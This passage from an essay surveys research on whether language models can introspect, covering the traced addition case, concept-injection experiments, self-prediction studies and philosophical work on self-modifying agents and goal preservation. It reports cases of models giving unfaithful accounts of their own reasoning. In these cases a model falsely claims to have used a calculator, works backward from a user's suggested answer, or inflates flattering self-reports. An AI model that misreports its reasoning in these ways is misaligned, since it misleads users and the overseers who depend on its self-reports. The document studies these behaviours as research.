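Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but it describes this method incorrectly. Researchers who traced the computation found that the last digit comes from something like a memorised table. Units that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 strengthen other units that favour an answer ending in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added up the tens.

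Without relying on the model's account, the researchers traced the longer conversation too and found the same groups of units active. They also tested whether the table matters by interfering with it. In one text, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a scientific journal appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, and the model predicted 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with the activity for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

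The mismatch comes from training. The model learned to calculate because training rewarded correct predictions, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they add. Nothing made the explanation depend on the calculation. If the model used its own explanation to improve its addition, it would try to fix a carrying step that does not appear in the trace.

The model's accounts of its own reasoning are sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the trace confirmed that it had taken the steps it wrote down. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. In a third case, the user suggested an answer, and the model chose steps that would lead to that answer.

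### Telling introspection from a good guess

A model can also describe itself correctly from what it has read, so researchers who test for introspection look for privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. A person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while others must judge from her face or what she tells them.

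Felix Binder and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to imaginary prompts, such as the second letter of the word it would write next. They then trained another model on the same record of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions about the first model. Since both had the same evidence, a better score for the first model would suggest privileged access. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only about 32% of the time. The method failed on more complex tasks.

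Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may have achieved this result simply by simulating its own answer. Similarly, a person can predict what she would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu, and she has an advantage over a stranger because she uses her own tastes. This tells her what she would choose, but not how her brain makes the choice.

Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage in two studies from 2025. In one, they asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's, but they did not. The other study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), tested whether models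 know their own temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues had four models judge sentences written at low or high temperatures. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and their reports followed the style of the sentence, which any reader could see, rather than the actual setting.

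*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) extends the doubt to behaviour that matters more in practice, such as whether a model gives in to pushback, misuses a tool or lies under pressure. Across nine evaluations, researchers measured how often models did these things and asked the models to predict the rates. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own. More capable models showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves. The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. The models seem to rely on a general theory of AI assistants, much as the shoppers in the stocking experiment relied on a general theory of shopping.

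### Planting a concept in a model

An experimenter who changes a model's internal state knows what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026) used this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, working with Anthropic's models. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activity for requests about other words. He then added the remaining pattern to the model's activity while it processed an unrelated prompt:

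h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer passes on, v is the pattern for the concept, α sets the strength of the addition, and h′ is the altered list.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could plant "thoughts" in it and would do so in some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. In one trial the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about something else, and only then reported a planted thought.

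Claude Opus 4.1 detected the planted concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a concept in any of 100 trials where none was planted. Lindsey also checked whether the patterns simply made the model more inclined to answer yes, and found that they did not raise the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials, so it was probably not claiming them just to mention the concept.

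Failures were more common than successes. The model once denied detecting anything when "ocean" was planted, and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger patterns took over the answer or made it unreadable. The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

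Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier internal activity when it isn't asked to report on that activity. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in its activity before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own, so its answer depended on more than the visible text. But it was then claiming an intention that the experimenter had supplied, like the people who defended a choice of photograph they had not made.

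Models also have some control over their internal activity. Lindsey told them to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums, and the activity pattern for that subject grew stronger. The pattern was weaker when he told them not to think about the subject, but still stronger than usual.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported that a concept had been planted in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials. But both named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of answers and Llama in at most 12.9%.

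The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had planted. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and nearly three quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content. The planted pattern also makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, and this alone sometimes leads the model to name it correctly.

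To test this explanation, they replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept word. This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detecting that there was one by up to 11.4. In both models, the word helped more with naming than with detection at every layer.

Some of the detections were also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received a planted thought as that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where this problem was small, it still claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands. Under the same conditions, it reported planted thoughts more often than it made this or any other absurd claim tested, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

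Singh and colleagues asked whether that effect involves introspection. In Lindsey's design, every trial that alters the model's activity also puts the model in an unusual state. Singh's team added trials that left the activity alone but told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these prompts as planted thoughts. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, also failed to distinguish planted thoughts from manipulated text.

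They add that even a perfect score would not show that a system represents its own thoughts in any richer sense. A simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer grew too large, without any such representation. Requiring that representation is a higher standard than the definition of introspection used so far, which requires only that the state cause the report. Reports of planted concepts meet the lower standard in some trials. The higher standard matters more for redesign, because a rule that detects any irregularity does not identify the part to change.

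Singh and colleagues found a different flaw in tests that never alter the model. In one test, researchers sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model examples, and asked it to sort new sentences the same way. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the model. When the researchers arranged the groups so that the meaning of the sentences did not help, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

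### How a model detects a planted concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects a planted pattern. Units in the later layers, called gates, push the model to answer no. In the layers just after the planted pattern, many other units each respond to changes in a particular direction. A strong enough change activates enough of these units to suppress the gates, and the model can then answer yes. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits the findings of Lederman and Mahowald.

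Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a similar arrangement for factual questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that make it more likely to say it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. This usually works, but a familiar name can suppress them even when the model does not know the answer. When the model was asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write.

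The ability to detect planted concepts seems to come from a late stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma reported detecting a concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had planted one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another model, whose intermediate versions are public, false alarms fell to almost zero after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone.

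Detection rates are low partly because the models are biased against answering yes. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate at one setting rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. They also trained a single fixed pattern to add to the model's activity. On concepts not used in training, adding this pattern raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept by about 55 points, with no false alarms. According to the same paper, another team raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to nearly 40% by including accurate information about introspection in the prompt.

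| Experiment | Reported a planted concept | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | At least 20% | About 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each figure (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal pattern (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

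The table does not rank the models, because the researchers chose different layers and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training models to explain themselves

If a model's self-descriptions come from texts about other minds, training it on correct descriptions of itself might improve them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested this by training models to describe what a pattern in the network represents, predict the effect of replacing part of the network's activity, and predict how removing part of the input would change the answer. Researchers obtained the correct answers with interpretability tools. After training, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other model was more capable.

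This is the best evidence so far that a model can have an advantage in explaining itself, but the advantage may come from similarity. The more closely an explaining model resembled its target, the better it did. A model can more easily interpret patterns encoded the way it encodes information, and a near copy could do this about as well from outside. The training also depended on measurements already made with outside instruments. It may make such measurements easier to obtain, but it does not show that a model can discover facts about itself that could not be found with those instruments.

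Models can learn to report planted concepts in the same way. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model learned to name concepts that had not come up in its training, such as "volcano". Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa later reached detection rates of up to 95.5% and naming rates of up to 71.2% on new concepts, again without false alarms. The training also made their models worse at refusing requests.

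A model's advantage in predicting itself has not held up for ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers. They also trained each model on the claims about the other. Both kinds of training improved the predictions substantially, but the models predicted their own answers no better than each other's. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that some standard tests of whether a model can put another network's activity into words can be solved without any access to that activity.

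These results can be reconciled if the advantage depends on what a model has to explain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* included some questions about patterns inside the network, for which a shared code is useful. Any capable model can learn to judge claims about behaviour from examples of that behaviour.

### What a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude for the concepts it was ready to mention, rather than asking it what it could report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input rose slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually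 writes, averaged over many contexts. A pattern of activity that tends to make the model write "France" later counts as a representation of France that the model is ready to verbalise, even if it does not write the word this time.

The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is the small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. So most of the model's activity does not depend on the representations it is ready to put into words.

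The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress. Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries, according to their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026).

The J-space may explain the addition case, whether or not the comparison with consciousness holds. The numbers and the answer may have been in the J-space, where the model could report them, while the lookup table worked outside it. The model would then have had to fill in the method from what it knew about arithmetic. But a model can be ready to mention a concept without having information about itself. A representation of France contains information about France, but not about which units hold that representation or how they became active. A mind that could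 report everything in its workspace would know a good deal about what it was thinking, but might still know very little about the mechanism it wanted to rebuild.

### Opaque in opposite places

People can usually describe their goals and strategies better than the processes that let them recognise a face or form a grammatical sentence. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) considers whether machines might show the reverse, with good access to their operations and poor access to their goals. He calls this the crossed-opacities hypothesis. In the current version of the paper, he argues that a machine would have this profile only if it contained a description of its own operations and used that description to change them.

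Koch's model for such a machine is 3-LISP, a programming language that the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described in 1984. In 3-LISP, a running program can obtain a description of its own interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions, and change how the interpreter proceeds. The description is accurate because Smith designed the language that way, so 3-LISP is an example of the legibility that Yudkowsky and Sotala hoped engineers could build into a mind.

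Language models do not have this design, and the experiments do not show the reverse profile in them. An engineer can read their weights, but the addition case and the guesses of "apple" suggest that the models themselves, like people, have little access to their own operations. They also seem to have little access to their own tendencies, since a general description of AI assistants predicts their behaviour as well as their own answers do. It is too early to call them worse than people at this, because nobody has given both the same test. Koch warns against comparing what a person says about herself with what a researcher reads out of a network. Zhang and colleagues call what current models have "quasi-introspection" and find no evidence that any of them has complete access to itself.

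The experiments also leave open whether self-reports can help a model modify itself. Some show internal activity affecting a report, and Lindsey's test with the inserted word shows a model using its earlier activity to judge its own output. But no model in these experiments uses a report about its own workings to make a lasting change to itself. When Macar and colleagues improved Gemma's detection, they decided what to train and judged the result. *Strangers to Themselves* comes closer to connecting self-knowledge with change, but the change came from the training, not from the model using what it had learned about itself. Training a model on the record of its own behaviour taught it some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

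Researchers might be able to test for the missing step by planting a pattern that changes how a model that is bad at addition represents its own weakness, then checking whether it selects different practice. If it did, the modification would be reflexive in Koch's sense, but the model's addition would probably not improve much, because the planted representation would be false.

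## Whether unlimited self-modification would destroy self-understanding

The philosopher David Roden argues in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015) that a mind able to change anything about itself would lose the ability to understand itself in terms of beliefs and desires. Writers such as Omohundro and Sotala, by contrast, expect a machine mind's self-understanding to grow with its power over its own mechanism.

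Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself and remain an agent with the same ability. He took the idea from Omohundro's paper on AI drives. In his example, the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy for this, but a hyperplastic agent can find the cells and pathways involved and rewire them so that milk no longer activates the memories. Roden uses "brain" for whatever mechanism does the agent's thinking, so the agent could be a machine.

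Roden grants that the agent can rewire itself precisely, but he doubts it could know what the rewiring would do to its mind. The same change might also make it indifferent to cheese, or erase its memory of the kitchen where it used to drink milk. A complete list of the altered connections might not reveal these effects. Roden bases his doubt on Donald Davidson's theory of how minds relate to brains.

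### Why physics might not settle what someone believes

Davidson introduced his theory, anomalous monism, in 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* summarises it in three claims: mental events cause physical events, a natural law underlies every causal relationship, and no natural laws connect mental phenomena with physical ones. The claims seem inconsistent, because if thirst makes someone reach for a glass, a law should connect thirst with the movement of hands.

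Davidson's solution is that one event can have two descriptions. In an example of Roden's, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Forming this belief is also an event in her brain. A strict (exceptionless) law may cover the event under its physical description, but no strict law mentions beliefs about murder. So every mental event is a physical event, even though psychology does not reduce to physics.

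Davidson thought there could be no strict laws about beliefs because of how we attribute them. If a neighbour takes an umbrella out on a clear morning, we assume she expects rain. When she opens it against the sun, we revise our view of what she expects and what she wants. According to Davidson, we always look for the interpretation that makes the most sense of everything a person thinks and does, and further evidence can always change it. If a strict law tied the expectation of rain to one type of brain state, finding that state would settle whether she expected rain, whatever else we learned about her.

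Davidson did think the mental depends on the physical, in that two things cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. So a hyperplastic agent that disliked the result of a change could get its earlier beliefs back by restoring its earlier physical state, if its surroundings were the same. But being able to undo a change would not help the agent predict its result.

### An agent that cannot predict its own beliefs

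Roden assumes that a hyperplastic agent would change itself according to what he calls an Agenda, which rules out changes that would kill the agent or end its hyperplasticity and lists its other aims. He then asks whether the Agenda could include a psychological aim, such as no longer minding the taste of milk. The agent would have to know which physical changes would achieve this. Since Davidson's theory allows no strict laws connecting physical changes to psychological ones, Roden concludes that the agent could not reliably infer the psychological result of any physical change.

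Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent would have difficulty predicting itself from its psychology alone, because a change it makes for an unrelated reason might delete one of its beliefs. A person who believes that Lima is the capital of Peru can assume that she will go on believing it until she finds evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent cannot. Other agents of its kind and human observers would have the same difficulty predicting it. Roden concludes that beliefs and desires would be useless to hyperplastic agents, and that people could not understand such agents without giving up the concepts they use to understand each other.

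The arguments from embodiment start from a mind that cannot see or reach most of its own mechanism. Roden's hyperplastic agent instead has as much control over its mechanism as anyone could want, and this control makes its future beliefs unpredictable. People can predict roughly what they will want next year partly because they cannot easily change what they want. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and allows that nothing close to it may be possible in a world like ours. The argument is therefore most relevant to real machines if predicting their own beliefs gets gradually harder as their control over themselves increases.

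### How far rough regularities go

Prediction does not require strict laws. Davidson thought that only fundamental physics has such laws, yet other sciences predict a great deal. An anaesthetist knows that a certain dose will almost certainly make a patient unconscious, although no exceptionless law connects the drug with experience. Roden replies that such regularities hold only for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant. A hyperplastic agent could not assume that what it had learned about itself in one phase would apply in the next.

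This reply makes the argument depend less on Davidson than on how much the agent changes. A reductionist could share the worry, because even exact rules for reading beliefs from one type of brain might not work for another. Conversely, a follower of Davidson could expect rough regularities to survive many changes.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found regularities of this kind in language models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with results to forecast. For each case, a model answered 16 questions, some with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief,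 and used it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked much worse for weaker models. With the most capable ones, it also predicted well for an area or a phrasing of the decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. The same simple type of formula described models from several developers, but Smolin and Wilder had to estimate its numbers separately for each model. However, each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the study does not show that the regularities would survive self-modification.

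Researchers have also tried something close to the milk example. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for the part of a language model that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They found that the last layer before the output mattered most for the answer "Paris", as one would expect, followed by certain activity in a middle layer. Researchers can adjust that middle layer so that the model places the tower in Rome. The altered model generates advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, but it does not mention the Eiffel Tower when completing the sentence "Rome has a tower called".

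The researchers' edit changed several of the model's answers, but it had less effect than changing a person's belief about the tower would. This supports Roden's doubt about inferring psychological effects from physical changes, but it does not show that the inference is impossible in principle, since the researchers may have lacked a good enough account of how the model stores facts. They also discovered the limits of the edit by questioning the model, and an agent that edited itself could test its own answers in the same way.

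### Fixed parts and copies

Roden also moves quickly from what a hyperplastic agent can change to what it will change. Most people could give away everything they own tomorrow, but their friends can safely predict that they won't, because they don't want to. A hyperplastic agent could likewise decide to leave its knowledge of geography alone while it changed its reaction to milk. Roden could answer that the two might share parts of the mechanism, so changing one would damage the other. This problem would be serious in a network where each weight contributes to many abilities, but much smaller in a mind with separate modules.

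Even a hyperplastic agent has to keep one thing constant, its hyperplasticity. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether a change would preserve it, so to be sure of staying hyperplastic, a program would have to limit itself to changes it could check. Its behaviour would then have a stable feature on which it could base predictions.

The agent could also try the change on a copy of itself, give the copy some milk and see what it says and does. Davidson's own theory suggests that this could work, since he thought an interpreter could infer a person's beliefs from behaviour without any law linking beliefs to brain states. If the copy does not edit itself during the test, it is no harder to interpret than any other agent with the same design. How much a test on a copy can guarantee about later behaviour is a separate problem.

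A reductionist can reject Roden's argument at the start. Roden acknowledges that some accounts of reduction do not require laws linking psychological terms to physical ones, and that psychology may be no less law-like than other sciences. He assumes for the sake of argument that Davidson's theory is right or can be repaired.

The philosopher Ted Honderich objected to Davidson's theory by comparing mental properties to the colour of pears on a grocer's scale. The colour has no effect on the reading. If physical laws account for all causation in a brain, the fact that an event is a belief may be equally irrelevant to what the event causes. Davidson replied that one event causes another however we describe them, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this implausible. If Honderich is right, a hyperplastic agent that stopped thinking of itself as having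 beliefs would lose a useful way to summarise its behaviour but would not overlook any of the causes.

### Reading beliefs inside a machine

If an instrument could read beliefs from a machine's internal state, a self-editing agent could check the psychological effect of every change. Chalmers calls research towards this goal propositional interpretability. A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that it is hot outside, and someone can believe it, want it to be true or suppose it. Detecting which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

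Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list an AI system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Davidson limited his interpreter to evidence from behaviour, whereas the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody has such complete information about a person, but engineers nearly have it for an AI system.

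Present methods can do part of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a small program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. When researchers changed the activity so that the probe would detect a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The researchers needed to know the true state of the board to train the probe, and they needed a new probe for each proposition. The correct answers aren't available for most of what a language model might believe, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals. In a hyperplastic agent, a probe trained before a change might also misread the network afterwards.

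*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, questions whether there is a single correct log to find. It draws on an argument by W. V. Quine and Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain everything an agent does equally well. A log would then partly reflect its designer's choices. Smolin and Wilder found a simple case of this ambiguity, in which some of the weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to act when the action was described as a bet. The models could have been inconsistent, or they could have been treating bets as something to avoid. If both interpretations predict the same answers, an agent could use either to predict its own behavior, though it might not be able to tell which was true.

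Chalmers also suggests extending "belief" and "desire" to cover much simpler states. In this broad sense, a thermostat represents a room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. Roden's agent would then have beliefs and goals too, since it has an Agenda and chooses the changes it expects to fulfil that Agenda, but it might describe them differently. Roden says that hyperplastic agents would need "an entirely different idiom", one that refers only to states they can reliably infer from their physical make-up. For example, the agent might want signals from its taste sensors to stop reaching a particular circuit, instead of wanting not to mind milk.

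An agent that could predict, explain and redesign itself in these terms would have the kind of self-understanding that matters for redesign. Roden's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the agent could not understand itself in psychological terms, and the agent might not miss those terms. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, suggests that humanity's successors might share a rich form of thought without language and lose the capacity for beliefs that a sentence can express. The loss would matter more to people who had to deal with such an agent. As Chalmers points out, a description of a system's algorithm may predict its actions very well but be too hard for people to follow, and it may not reveal the system's reasons.

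### Whether it would still be the same system

If a system can change both its picture of itself and its evaluation criterion, it becomes unclear what makes the later system the same as the earlier one. For ordinary software, outside records such as a version history answer that question. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks what could answer it for a system that can also rewrite the tests it would use to recognise itself.

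Perrier argues that every modification needs something that stays unmodified. A car with a new engine and paint is still the same car if it has the same chassis, but if every part changes at once, one car has replaced another. Perrier calls the unmodified part a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. In weak self-modification, the system leaves unchanged some structure that secures its identity. In strong self-modification, no structure is exempt, so whether the system is still the same depends on which feature an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

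The paper expresses this in algebra with three operations. U updates the system, D labels its components to distinguish them, and R builds the system's representation of itself from those labels. Perrier then asks whether the order of updating and labelling matters:

[U, D] = UD − DU

If the result is zero, the order makes no difference and the distinctions survive the update. The order does matter for a light switch if D labels "on" as 1 and "off" as 2, and U flips the switch. When the switch starts on, labelling it and then flipping it gives "off" with the label 1, but flipping it first gives "off" with the label 2.

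Perrier proves that when the order matters for U and D, it generally matters for U and R too, though the differences can cancel out, for instance if the self-representation treats "on" and "off" alike. So a self-description carried through an update will usually differ from the one the updated system would produce afresh. For example, if a language model records that it loses the carry after the fourth digit and then trains until it no longer does, the old record is wrong.

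The algebra does not establish the larger claim about identity. The light switch meets Perrier's formal condition for strong self-modification if its self-representation is its label, although flipping the switch does not change what "on" and "off" mean. The same equation can describe a system that changes under a fixed standard and one that changes the standard, and only the second raises the problem. An outdated self-description also differs from "This sentence is false", to which Perrier compares strong self-modification, because it involves no contradiction and the system can replace it.

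According to Perrier, existing systems do not reach the strong form. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, and Promptbreeder, which rewrites the prompts that guide a language model, both leave part of their evaluation or representation fixed. Perrier argues that a superintelligence would reach the strong form, because maximal adaptivity means being able to change every component. But such a system need not change them all at once. It could revise its evaluation criterion while keeping its self-model, then revise the self-model while keeping the new criterion. This fits Koch's view that each revision relies on some standard that stays fixed during it.

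After enough steps, such a system might have nothing left of the original, like the ship of Theseus after every plank has been replaced. A programmer who follows the version history may call it the same system, while a user who relied on its old goals may call it a new one. If the system makes two copies that then develop differently, each has an unbroken history, but they cannot both be the original, so an unbroken history is not enough to settle the matter. Copies can diverge even without changes to their weights. When Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models later gave depended on which line of reasoning they had followed.

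A system can study and redesign its present mechanism without deciding whether it is the same system as before. That question matters more to people who relied on its earlier goals and commitments, but even if it is the same system, it may no longer have those goals.

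## Whether a mind can verify a changed version of itself

A mind that rewrites itself many times needs every new version to work and to keep the goals of the old one. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving those goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Testing can improve these odds, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a mind could prove that a change is safe before making it.

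In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives another reason to want proofs. A machine that aims to collect as much reward as possible over its whole life could fully test only one new way of behaving, because the test would take its whole life. A proof about how a program will behave can be much shorter than the behaviour.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, has two main parts that run at the same time. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot. The proof searcher looks for improvements to any part of the program, including itself.

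The machine starts with a list of axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. They describe how each instruction changes the contents of the hardware, what the initial program is, how the environment may respond and how much each outcome is worth. The program can contain a description of itself without an endless regress, for the same reason that a quine can print its own text. The machine then proceeds as follows:

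1. The searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs, and gives the simpler ones more time. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a recorded observation or a valid inference, so they cannot slip in a false step.
2. One of them proposes a piece of code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof about it.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that running the new code now has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program.
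4. If it does, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher and the utility function.

The target theorem compares a proposed rewrite with every alternative, because continuing with the present program includes searching for other rewrites. If the machine could expect to find a much better rewrite soon, and making this one would ruin that chance, it could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given the axioms and the initial search method. The proof need not calculate the utility of switching or of continuing. If a replacement subroutine would run twice as fast and take only a moment to install, it may be easy to show that switching is better without knowing by how much.

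The machine must also prove that a new utility function is useful according to its present one before adopting it, even if the new one would give enormous rewards.

These guarantees depend on how well the axioms describe the machine and its environment. A robot whose axioms leave out rust could prove that a new way of working is best and still seize up. The machine must also ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a machine, since it never has to judge every possible rewrite, but it may reject many good changes. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much without a proof either, but engineers regularly adopt changes to neural networks because they work in experiments, without proof that they will keep working.

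Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build one. Steunebrink thought one problem had been solved, that of letting a program inspect itself at any time. His system, Sleight, divided its work into blocks so small that on an ordinary desktop computer it had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so.

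He was still working on giving the program a formal description of how its own code behaves. He also did not know how well automated provers would work, since they are usually used to reason about things that stay fixed, whereas a Gödel machine's proofs are about running code that includes the prover. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, but no one has written axioms that describe a realistic environment well enough to prove that a new training method will help in it. Steunebrink mentioned another possible obstacle, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

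### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. One might expect T to be able to vouch for itself, by proving of any statement P that if T proves P, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, T can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

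So if T vouched for its own proofs of "1 + 1 = 3", it would prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it proves that it proves L, and from these two results it proves P. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". We assumed that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". From these two statements, T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is L. So T proves L without the supposition, and by the earlier reasoning it proves P.

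Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better agents that do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, when the agents share axioms, the first can trust the rest only if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

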